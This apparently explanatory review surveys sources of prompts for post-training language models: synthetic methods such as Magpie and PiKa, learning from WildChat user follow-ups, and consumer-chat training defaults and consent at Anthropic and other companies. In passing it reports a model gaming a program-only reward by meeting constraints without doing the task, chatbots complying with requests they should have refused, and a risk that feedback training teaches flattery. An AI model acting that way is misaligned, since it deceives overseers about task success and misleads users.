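Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five of the study's tests (the fifth was IFEval). The paper's title slightly overstates their advantage, since the Skywork reward model did better on both chat tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

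Arena-Hard scores range from 32.6 to 55.1 across methods that all drew on the same source of prompts, although the training sets weren't identical because each DPO method selected its own most informative pairs. This range is several times the 4.9 points that Tülu lost on AlpacaEval when WildChat was removed. If researchers change both the prompts and the responses in a comparison, they could easily mistake an effect of the responses for an effect of the prompts.

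The method also does little for requests where a bad answer could do the most harm. The researchers had filtered out toxic conversations, and checklist scores matched the correct choice in only 71.4% of safety comparisons on a standard benchmark, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. They say checklists are no substitute for safety training.

### Magpie: prompts drawn from a chat model

The best results for synthetic prompts come from methods that need no logs at all. Magpie, which supplied the synthetic side of the comparison by Ma and colleagues, exploits the way chat models read a conversation. Software puts a marker before the user's message, another after it, and a third where the assistant's response should begin. Magpie supplies only the first marker, which I'll write as $u$. The model continues the text, and what usually follows that marker is a user's message:

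$$x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, x, a).$$

Here $x$ is the invented prompt, $a$ stands for the markers that introduce the response, and $y$ is the response the same model then writes. Repeating this with random sampling produces a dataset of any size without seed questions or human writers.

*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on real conversations, on Magpie and on several other synthetic datasets. All the models started from the pretrained Llama-3-8B and received only SFT. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length, and the Arena-Hard figures are win rates against GPT-4.

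| Training set | Source of prompts | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Real users | 112,000 | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| WildChat | Real users | 652,000 | 14.8% | 11.7% |
| UltraChat | Synthetic | 208,000 | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mostly synthetic | 1 million | 12.4% | 7.7% |
| Magpie-Pro | Synthetic | 300,000 | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| PiKa | Synthetic | 30,000 | 32.8% | 33.5% |

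WildChat beat the older synthetic datasets but lost badly to Magpie-Pro and to PiKa, the team's own dataset. Both tests consist of questions based on what real users asked, so their subject matter can't have biased them against real prompts and, if anything, should have helped WildChat.

The responses are the more likely explanation. WildChat's are whatever the 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. When Ma and colleagues had the same model answer both kinds of prompt, the real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M beat Magpie's. Their corpus and test were different, so this doesn't prove that WildChat's prompts would also beat Magpie-Pro's, but it makes the old responses a plausible reason for much of WildChat's deficit.

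Chat scores are also a poor guide to the rest of a model's behaviour, so a developer shouldn't choose a prompt pool on them alone. Lambert and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Magpie model with their finished Tülu 3 of the same size. The Magpie model scored higher on AlpacaEval (49.0 to 34.5) but lower on IFEval (38.8 to 82.4) and safety (46.4 to 85.5). The two models differ in their whole training recipes, and Tülu 3's also includes many synthetic prompts, so the gap isn't evidence for real prompts in particular.

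### PiKa and the case for difficult prompts

With only 30,000 examples, PiKa beat both Magpie-Pro and Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 10 million examples and scored 28.4% on AlpacaEval and 24.5% on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of PiKa's questions. They argue that easy questions teach a model only surface patterns, while hard ones draw out detailed knowledge and reasoning that also improve its answers to easier questions.

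GPT-4o wrote the questions in the PiKa dataset from descriptions of specialists in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, with one demanding question for each description. PiKa leaves out questions that were unsafe, uninformative or too easy. A model then wrote several responses to each remaining question, and a reward model picked the best. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of PiKa's questions at 7.4 on average, against 2.7 for Magpie-Pro's.

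The comparison with WildChat changes both the prompts and the responses. PiKa's prompts are synthetic and harder. Its responses are long, averaging about 1,300 tokens, and come from a newer process that keeps only the best of several attempts. A fairer test would generate responses to 30,000 WildChat prompts in the same way, then train the same model on each set.

The team tested difficulty more carefully within its own method, using 10,000 examples for each version. The AlpacaEval score rose from 21.9% with easy prompts to 24.4% with medium ones and 31.0% with expert ones. But a version made without the specialist descriptions scored only 13.8%, although GPT-4o rated its prompts slightly harder than those in the easy set. The descriptions therefore added eight points for some reason other than difficulty, perhaps because they make the prompts more varied. Harder questions also tend to get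 longer answers, and the test's adjustment for length may not fully remove that advantage.

Hard prompts don't have to be synthetic. A developer with a million logged conversations can pick out the hard ones, and LMArena's labels already make this possible. PiKa is therefore good evidence for choosing prompts carefully, but much weaker evidence for having models write them.

Training only on expert questions also has a drawback, because it leaves out other messages that real users send. The WildChat user who wrote that they were buying a junkyard car, for example, didn't ask an expert question or even a clear one. In the notation used earlier, PiKa sets $D(x)$ to zero for such messages, and its safety filter does the same for questions about something dangerous. A model trained on PiKa may still generalise well to both, but AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard weren't designed to test this.

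### Real users behind synthetic prompts

Magpie's prompts are synthetic in the sense that a model wrote them, but the model first had to learn what a user's message looks like. SFT with masking doesn't teach this directly, because the training loss excludes the prompts. The model presumably learned it from conversations in the pretraining text, from instruction data that developers add before post-training (as the Olmo team does), or from fine-tuning without masking. Any of these sources can contain messages from real people.

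The same is true of PiKa and the persona prompts. GPT-4o generated both, and OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opt out. We can't tell how much those conversations shaped the prompts GPT-4o generates, but a developer that uses these prompts may be benefiting from real logs it has never seen, collected under another company's consent rules.

So the success of synthetic prompts shows that a developer may not need to collect real ones if it has access to a model whose developer did, but it doesn't show that the field could do without them. If the original model underrepresents some kinds of users, every dataset generated from it could do the same. For example, if the model rarely produces messages from pensioners, generating ten times as many prompts won't fix that, although a developer who notices the gap can explicitly request such messages.

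### Real openings, simulated conversations

By 2026, developers were mixing real and synthetic text within a single conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one such recipe for Beam, an open-weight model built mainly for coding and agentic work. Reflection trained two intermediate models, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment, and then taught the final Beam to behave like both.

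The alignment model's SFT data included long chats that began with heavily filtered WildChat prompts and continued for up to 32 turns, with another model playing the user. These chats made up 15.1% of the examples and 24.5% of the tokens. Data shared with the agentic model, such as software engineering and science, made up more than half of both the examples and the tokens. To limit WildChat's repeated templates, the team kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster.

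Reflection also used WildChat for RL on instruction following. It took real requests and added invented constraints that a program could check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. A response earned a reward only if it passed the program's check and a judge found that it answered the request. Training with the program's check alone had led the model to satisfy the constraint without doing the task.

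This combination avoids the main obstacle that kept WildChat out of Tülu 3's RL stage. It also allows much more training from a small number of real prompts. But only the opening of each simulated chat is real. WildChat's users went on to write corrections, complaints and changes of mind in response to the answers they received, and the simulator replaces all of these with a model's guesses at what a user would say.

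## Learning from what the user says next: self-distillation on WildChat

Reflection's simulator replaces users' real corrections and complaints, but these can also serve as a training signal. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on them without a reward model, new responses or preference labels. Their method divides a chat log into triples of the conversation so far ($x$), the response ($y$) and the user's follow-up message ($o$). A conversation in which the user replied to five responses yields five triples, which overlap because each $x$ contains the earlier messages.

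### Comparing a response with hindsight

A chat model that has just read a complaint can often fix its response, but the improvement ends with the conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues make it last through self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself with extra information in view. They add the follow-up to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Then they compute how probable the model finds each token of the old response with and without that addition. If the $i$-th token has probability $b_i$ without the follow-up and $h_i$ with it, the token's advantage is

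$$A_i = \log \frac{h_i}{b_i}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model responds "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave the comma after YES a probability of 60%, but gives it only 3% when the complaint is added to its context. The comma's advantage is then $\log(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3. If YES itself goes from 50% to 55%, its advantage is about +0.1. The update therefore barely changes the probability of YES but strongly discourages continuing after it, so the model becomes more likely to stop there. A thumbs-down would have marked the whole response as bad, including the correct YES.

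### Finding conversations with feedback

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already used GPT-4 to identify WildChat conversations in which users reacted to a response. GPT-4 checked 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. It detected at least one sign in 12.8% of them. Dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by more than three to one.

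Shi and colleagues used these conversations for preference tuning. GPT-4 summarised what each user wanted and wrote a better response, which the team paired with the one the user had complained about. Training Microsoft's Phi 3 on these pairs, called WildFeedback, raised its AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 34.9. Pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with prompts from instruction collections, raised it to 32.5. With Qwen 2, UltraFeedback did slightly better, at 40.6 against 39.4. When each model wrote its own responses, WildFeedback did better for all three models tested, but by only 1.3 to 4.3 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained models evidently didn't depend on real complaints.

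Kleine Buening and colleagues set the rewritten responses aside and kept the original conversations. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations had no follow-up, and the other 14,000 yielded around 50,000 triples.

### Results

The team trained two Qwen3 models and two versions of Olmo 3, one taken after SFT and one after DPO. The table gives scores before and after training. "Hard prompts" (mathematics and coding tasks) and "creative writing" are the two parts of ArenaHard-v2. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

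| Model | Training logs | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
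| Olmo3-7B-SFT | WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

With WildFeedback, every model improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, which is encouraging for such messy data, but most of the gains are small. For example, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose from 83.9 to 85.0, which is about six more correct answers on the benchmark's 541 prompts.

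Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret follow-ups, and that smaller models get a weaker signal from them. A weaker signal may explain Qwen3-4B's loss in mathematics and coding, but not why it gained three times as much as the larger Qwen on open-ended chat. The team tuned the learning rate on Qwen3-4B and reused it for the other models, which may have helped Qwen3-4B.

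### Curated and uncurated logs

The second row of the table comes from 14,000 randomly sampled WildChat conversations, again with about 50,000 triples. Qwen3-8B kept roughly half of its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but its score on hard prompts fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 1.5. Because the amount of data was the same, the difference must come from the choice of conversations. On chat, selecting for feedback seems to contribute about as much to the gains as the method itself, and on mathematics and coding it may determine whether training helps at all.

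Even the random sample was probably filtered to include only multi-turn conversations. WildChat's conversations average about 2.5 turns, so 14,000 of them would normally contain only about 21,500 follow-ups, but the sample had 50,000.

Curation also brings back some of the outside supervision that the method is supposed to avoid. The training update needs no external judge, but GPT-4 chose the conversations in WildFeedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite WildChat responses in light of the user's follow-up, then discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. They call quality filtering essential for data this noisy.

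### Learning from another model's mistakes

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the logged responses, so the training was off-policy. Qwen learned from complaints about mistakes it might never have made, and got no feedback on mistakes of its own. Correcting exactly for this mismatch would require the probabilities that OpenAI's models gave to each token, which WildChat doesn't include.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, derived a limit on the resulting error for a version of the method. If $g_{\text{log}}$ is the update from logged responses and $g_{\text{on}}$ the update from the model's own, then

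$$\lVert g_{\text{log}} - g_{\text{on}} \rVert \le 2G\, D_{\text{TV}}.$$

Here $G$ is the largest update that any single position in a response can cause. $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the partial responses in the logs differ from those the model would write, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Two models rarely write the same long response word for word, so $D_{\text{TV}}$ is probably close to 1 and the bound guarantees very little.

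The results are better evidence that off-policy training can work, and they don't come from simply copying GPT's answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues used ordinary SFT to train Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Li and colleagues tested the method on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback. The model being trained generated the training responses, which should have helped. Yet Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score fell from 49.8 to 48.7. Li and colleagues may have put less effort into tuning this method because they were promoting a rival one, which reached 55.9 and 53.2. Still, the method's gains seem to depend on the setting.

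### What a follow-up can mean

In WildChat's first release, 39% of responses are the last message in their conversation, so they have no follow-up to learn from. The tenant who disliked the letter and left would have given this method no training signal about it. Silence may mean that the user was satisfied or that they gave up.

When users do write back, they often ask for something new. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify WildChat's user messages. Their figures imply that, excluding opening messages, 55% were new requests, 36% tried the earlier request again with some feedback, 7% repeated it unchanged and fewer than 2% expressed praise.

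A change of subject does little harm, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues. In one of their examples, a user who had asked for an email then asked for 27 times 4, and the advantages for the email's tokens were close to zero. Some unrelated follow-ups produced slightly positive advantages, as if the user had mildly approved of the previous response. These are a few illustrative cases, but they fit the result on random logs, where training helped less without doing serious damage.

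A change of mind is harder to handle because it looks like a correction. In another example, the user asks for an email draft to be rewritten in "a formal, professional tone", and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative advantages. The researchers expect the model to write more formally when later asked for help with work emails. But if the user had originally asked for a friendly email, training would still penalise the draft for following that request.

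Follow-ups can also contain facts the model had no way of knowing. If the tenant replies "I'm in Scotland", a model that sees that message will favour Scottish law. Training the model to match that response without seeing the message could teach it to guess where people live, when it would be better to ask.

Li and colleagues try to separate these cases by splitting each follow-up into parts. A "fix" is something any valid response needed, such as sticking to YES or NO. A "spec" is an optional preference, such as wanting an analogy from cooking, and a "null" gives no reliable direction. When Qwen3-8B sorted the parts from real logs, 19% were fixes, 43% were specs and 38% were nulls. Their method trains only the fixes into the model's default behaviour, while a second component decides when a spec applies. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the whole follow-up, so the model can learn one user's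 preference as its default for everyone.

Some of those tastes are bad. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts whose responses drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. Self-distillation could presumably also teach a model to flatter users who enjoy it, since the model adapts readily to users' preferences. In one experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, simulated users disliked filler praise, and the model learned to give less of it. In another, the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed its style. The team acknowledges that the method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation, and suggests adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up.

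### The argument from hidden preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method maximises what the user really wants, under assumptions they describe as idealised. Let $r(x,y,o)$ be the hidden value to the user of the exchange continuing with $o$, and $r(x,y)$ its average over the follow-ups they might send. The first assumption is that users favour follow-ups with a higher value:

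$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}.$$

The second is that a model shown the follow-up revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If $b(y)$ is a response's original probability and $h(y)$ its probability with the follow-up in view, then

$$h(y) \propto b(y)\, p(o \mid x, y).$$

The advantage of a whole response, averaged over follow-ups, then equals $r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$, where $Z$ is the factor that makes the follow-up probabilities add up to 1.

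Because $Z$ depends on the response $y$, maximising the advantage need not maximise the hidden value, as it would if $Z$ were the same for every response. Suppose one response is better than another by the same amount whatever the user types next. Then $r$ and $\log Z$ are both higher by that amount for the better response, and the two responses have the same advantage. The user would also send the same follow-ups with the same probabilities after either response, so the improvement couldn't be detected from the log.

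In the paper's own example, users are much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a response that broke this rule. Under the second assumption, Bayes' theorem then implies that seeing the complaint should make the rule-breaking response *more* probable. A real chat model treats the complaint as an instruction and makes that response less probable, which is what the method needs. The case for the method therefore rests on its benchmark results, because a model that behaved as the theory describes would learn to break the rule.

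### ThoughtTrace and what users leave unsaid

Even a perfect reading of follow-ups would miss the thoughts users don't type. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through the research platform Prolific to use chatbots for everyday tasks of their choosing. Participants privately noted why they sent each message and how they felt about each response. The dataset has 10,174 of these thoughts from 2,155 conversations with 20 models.

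In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip and gets a standard checklist. The user's notes show that they are an anxious, inexperienced traveller who finds the answer generic and thinks it overlooks the conference they are attending. But in their next message, they only ask for a structured breakdown. A model trained on that message might learn to use more headings, even though the user's complaint was about content.

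Users' messages often left out much of their reaction to the previous response. GPT-5.4 rated how well the messages conveyed these reactions on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.0. Three leading models also did poorly when asked to infer the reactions from the conversation, averaging 2.5 on a similar scale.

Users are especially likely to leave satisfaction unsaid. Clear approval made up 72% of the recorded reactions, but praise made up about 1% of user messages in WildChat. The people and tasks differ, but the gap is large enough that a developer who learns only from follow-ups will probably hear far more about failures than about responses worth keeping.

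To test whether users' private thoughts are useful for training, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses that users disliked, guided by either the user's private thought or their next message. They then used DPO to train Qwen3.5-4B to prefer the rewrites to the originals. The scores are win rates on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style.

| Training data | Pairs | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.5% |
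| WildChat, guided by messages | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| ThoughtTrace, guided by messages | 450 | 43.6% |
| ThoughtTrace, guided by thoughts | 1,000 | 48.1% |

Thoughts beat messages by 4.5 points, but they also supplied more than twice as many pairs. The researchers left the numbers unequal on purpose, since both sets came from the same conversations and finding more dissatisfaction is part of the value of thoughts. The comparison is a fair test of which source is more useful to collect, but testing whether a thought makes for a better rewrite than a message would require equal numbers of pairs. The count for messages may also be too low, because the team dropped any shorter than six words, such as "make it shorter".

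Asking participants for their thoughts may also change those thoughts. Participants knew that the researchers would judge the quality of their notes, which probably encouraged clearer and stronger opinions than people normally have about a packing list.

The largest jump in the table, 19 points, came from ordinary WildChat messages with GPT-5.4 writing the new responses. Much of that gain may reflect learning from a stronger model. The experiment has no version in which GPT-5.4 answers the same prompts without seeing any feedback.

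*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* did include that comparison. GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses to WildChat prompts where users had complained about the original response, either with the complaint in view or from scratch. Mistral-7B scored 6.32 on MT-Bench after SFT on the responses written with the complaint in view, and 5.77 after SFT on those written from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, the order reversed, with 31.8 for responses written with the complaint in view and 51.7 for those written from scratch. The researchers suspect that learning to guess unspoken wishes made the model worse at following instructions that were already clear.

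## Anthropic's 2025 switch to training on consumer chats

WildChat's users had to agree twice to the publication of their conversations before they could type anything. On commercial chatbots, users usually control how their conversations are used through a setting, and its default can greatly affect how many prompts are available for training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its default in 2025, so its policies document both approaches.

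Anthropic's June 2024 privacy policy allowed the company to train on a consumer's chats if the user had opted in or had sent feedback on a response. The company could also use chats flagged for safety review, mainly to train models that detect misuse. Unless many users opted in, most of the real prompts it could use came from conversations that someone had rated or a classifier had flagged. People probably rate the responses that please or annoy them most, so these prompts would underrepresent ordinary requests.

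### What Anthropic asked its users

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. The change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including API access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users got a pop-up and could postpone their choice until a deadline, which MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported as 28 September. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

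The permission covers new chats and any old ones the user resumes. Anthropic may use the entire conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, so one new message may make all the earlier ones available for training. If the tenant had asked about the deposit in July and returned to the same chat in November for a second letter, the July messages would probably become available too.

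If users give permission, Anthropic may also store their chats in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. For users who refuse, the company kept its existing 30-day retention period, which seems to mean that a chat leaves its storage systems within 30 days of the user deleting it.

A user can stop Anthropic from using stored chats in future training runs by turning the setting off, or exclude a single chat by deleting it. Neither step affects training that has already started or models already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

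Opting out also has two exceptions. Anthropic still trains on conversations that users give feedback on and on those flagged for safety review, according to a clause recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. A tenant who had opted out and then clicked the thumbs-down under the letter would have given Anthropic the whole conversation to keep for up to five years.

### The company's reasons and the critics' objections

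Anthropic said that the chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This is credible, because existing classifiers did poorly on the real prompts in ToxicChat. The company also expected later models to improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. The open recipes offer less support for that, since Tülu 3 lost less than a point on each coding test when trained without WildChat. But WildChat has no equivalent of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the company may well gain more.

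Critics focused on the pop-up. It had a large black "Accept" button above a line about training in smaller print, with a switch already set to "On". *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* warned that many users might press the button without reading what they were agreeing to. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* also objected to the faint "Not now" button. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

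Anthropic's help pages describe users who "choose to allow" training, while its terms let it train "unless you opt out". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) classes the new arrangement as opt-out. That seems right, because the pop-up asking users about training had the switch already set to allow it, and a user could accept without noticing. Anthropic did show the pop-up to every active user, and it gained no new permission from people who never came back. The same pop-up would have been opt-in if Anthropic had left the switch blank and required users to choose yes or no.

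### Why companies rarely rely on consent

The Decoder argues that the design, a preset switch under a large "Accept" button, breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its guidelines on deceptive design that consent must be freely given, informed and unambiguous. The preset switch fits that standard poorly.

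The argument works only if Anthropic needs consent. The GDPR also lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests", provided that the processing is necessary and that people's rights don't outweigh those interests. Wheeler notes that Anthropic claims in its revised policy a legitimate interest in making sure that AI benefits society. On this basis, Anthropic doesn't have to ask users first, though they have a right to object. A confusing screen would presumably still count against the company, because it could keep users from noticing that they can object.

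OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also lists legitimate interests as the legal ground for training on users' content. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) does the same for ordinary chats, but lists consent as the ground for using audio and recordings of live sessions to improve its services, which is off by default. Google therefore lets users opt out for chats but applies a stricter opt-in rule to their voices and camera feeds. The type of file is a crude guide to how much protection a conversation needs, since a typed account of an illness can be at least as private as a recording of someone asking for the weather.

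In Canada, Anthropic's 2024 policy relied on consent, which could be express or implied depending on the circumstances and the sensitivity of the information. This standard is hard to apply to chats because nobody knows, when a user accepts the terms, how sensitive a conversation will be.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Briceño (2025) that Americans therefore have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training, unlike people in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they had built with it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that none of the three was a large language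 model developer, and that the FTC had taken no privacy action against any such developer as of September 2025.

### Defaults at other companies

King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 documents covering the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They conclude that, after Anthropic's change, all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinner for Amazon. Its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot saying that the company might review and keep interactions to improve its AI models.

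The companies differed more in how they treated teenagers. Anthropic bars users under 18, Microsoft excludes them from training, and Google trains on their chats only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from age 13 and didn't set out a separate rule for teenagers, so the team thinks they probably train on teenagers' chats by default.

The table gives the rules for adults with personal accounts.

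| Product | Default | Ways to object | Left out of training | Human review | Effect on past chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | On | Setting; incognito chats | Business, government, education and API use | Not described in its help pages on training | Stored chats stay out of future runs |
| ChatGPT | On | Setting or privacy portal; temporary chats | Business and API use, unless the customer opts in | Yes | Opt-out covers new chats |
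| Gemini | On | "Keep Activity" setting; temporary chats | Audio and live recordings, unless the user agrees | Yes | Opt-out covers future chats; reviewed ones stay for up to three years |
| Meta AI | On | Opt-out in Europe; none in the US | Private messages between people | Yes | Deleted chats stay out of future training |
| Copilot | On | Setting | Work accounts, signed-out users, uploaded files, six countries | Yes, with no opt-out | Microsoft's pages conflict |

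Meta is the hardest company to opt out of. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data, and Briceño found in November 2025 that American users had no way to opt out. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans could opt out when Meta began training on their public posts and chatbot conversations in May 2025. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Americans could at least delete a chat, which Meta said would keep it out of future training.

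Microsoft wrote in a Copilot FAQ that opting out excludes past, present and future conversations from training. On a later page, Microsoft promises this only for future conversations, and that page covers only the version of the app that the company began replacing in August 2026. A user checking whether last year's chats are excluded could easily get the wrong answer.

### What a valid choice would need

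People can't agree to a use they don't know about. Anthropic's pop-up said it would use chats "to train and improve Anthropic AI models", which is more direct than OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues think OpenAI's wording invokes guilt by presenting refusal as a failure to help other users. Neither company's wording mentions that a model may practise on a user's message many times, or that a stranger may read it. Meta disclosed in 2023 that people review some chats, and King and colleagues cite press interviews with contractors who said they routinely saw details that identified Meta's users.

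King and colleagues expect most people to keep the default unless a company prompts them clearly or makes it easy to opt out. They base this on general research about defaults and don't measure how many chatbot users know about the setting or change it. By their reasoning, Anthropic's pop-up should have led more people to opt out than a switch users have to find themselves, even though the company had preselected consent.

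Users should also lose little by refusing. Anthropic does well here, since people who refuse can still use the chatbot, whereas visitors to WildChat and the Arena had to agree or leave. Gemini users lose more, because Google's "Keep Activity" setting controls both training and the saving of chats. Someone who turns it off to avoid training has their new chats kept for only 72 hours. Copilot has a separate switch for training, which shows that a company can separate the two settings.

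Withdrawing a conversation after training is difficult because a developer can drop it from the prompt pool but can't easily find and undo what the model has learned from it. The companies can do more about chats they haven't yet used for training. Anthropic promises to stop using them, while OpenAI says that deletion may not reach content it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

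These promises conflict with another privacy measure. Anthropic also separates chats from the user's ID before using them, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. To remove a person's chats later, it must be able to trace them back to that person. Cutting every link protects the user better if someone steals the training data, but it makes withdrawal impossible. A company could keep the link in a separate, secure system until training begins, which would preserve the right to withdraw for as long as withdrawing has any effect.

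Users' chats can contain personal data about people who were never asked whether it could be used for training. Anthropic encourages users not to process personal data with Claude, and Google asks its users to respect other people's rights, but a tenant can hardly get help with a dispute without describing the landlord. Anthropic has a privacy policy for non-users, so the landlord can ask it to delete personal data about them. In practice, the landlord would have to know that the conversation existed, and Anthropic might struggle to find it once it had removed names. Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

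Requiring consent from everyone mentioned in a chat is unrealistic because it would rule out most conversations about work, family or money. A better way to protect third parties is to remove identifying details before training and discard conversations where that isn't possible. This makes the developer responsible for a landlord's privacy, even when the tenant who wrote about them has agreed to the chat's use in training.

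King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for training. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the digital rights group EFF asks only that users always be able to opt out. Choosing between these rules means weighing people's control over their conversations against how broad a range of prompts the pool covers.

### Who is missing from the pool

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from its API customers, but the big developers now train on the public's chats by default and exclude business customers unless they agree. Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Will Learn From Your Prompts and Code* reports that GitHub likewise trains on data from programmers on individual plans by default but excludes those on business plans.

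A prompt pool drawn from consumer chats is likely to be short of contract reviews, internal reports and the automated requests that companies' software sends. Many people use personal accounts for work, though, which narrows the gap. For example, the pool includes Claude Code sessions on personal plans, so it still contains plenty of programming.

Some exclusions remove part of a request. Anthropic doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, and Microsoft doesn't train on uploaded files. This protects the people named in the files. But if a user asks for a summary of an attached lease, the log may contain the question but not the lease. Such a log is as hard to reuse as a coding agent's log without the code.

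Privacy law also affects which languages the pool contains. Microsoft doesn't train Copilot on conversations from users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, and says it will expand gradually so that it complies with local laws. The pool can still include Portuguese speakers outside Brazil, but it probably contains few requests from Korean speakers, since most of those with access to Copilot presumably live in South Korea.

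People who object can also skew the pool if they ask for different things from everyone else. Suppose a type of request $x$ makes up a share $D(x)$ of the pool and a share $D_{\text{obj}}(x)$ of the objectors' chats. If objectors account for a fraction $q$ of all consumer chats, the true share is

$$T(x) = (1-q)\,D(x) + q\,D_{\text{obj}}(x).$$

In a hypothetical example, questions about divorce make up 2% of the pool and 6% of the objectors' chats. If objectors account for 10% of all chats, the true share is 2.4%, and the pool understates it by a sixth. Under an opt-in rule where only 5% of chats come from people who agree, the same rates give a true share of 5.8%, and the pool has only about a third as many divorce questions as it should.

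Better coverage is an argument for opt-out rules, since a pool that includes almost everyone must be fairly representative of consumers as a whole. But part of the improvement comes from people who would have refused if they had noticed the switch. Including more of them makes the pool more representative but weakens the claim that the people in it agreed to be there.

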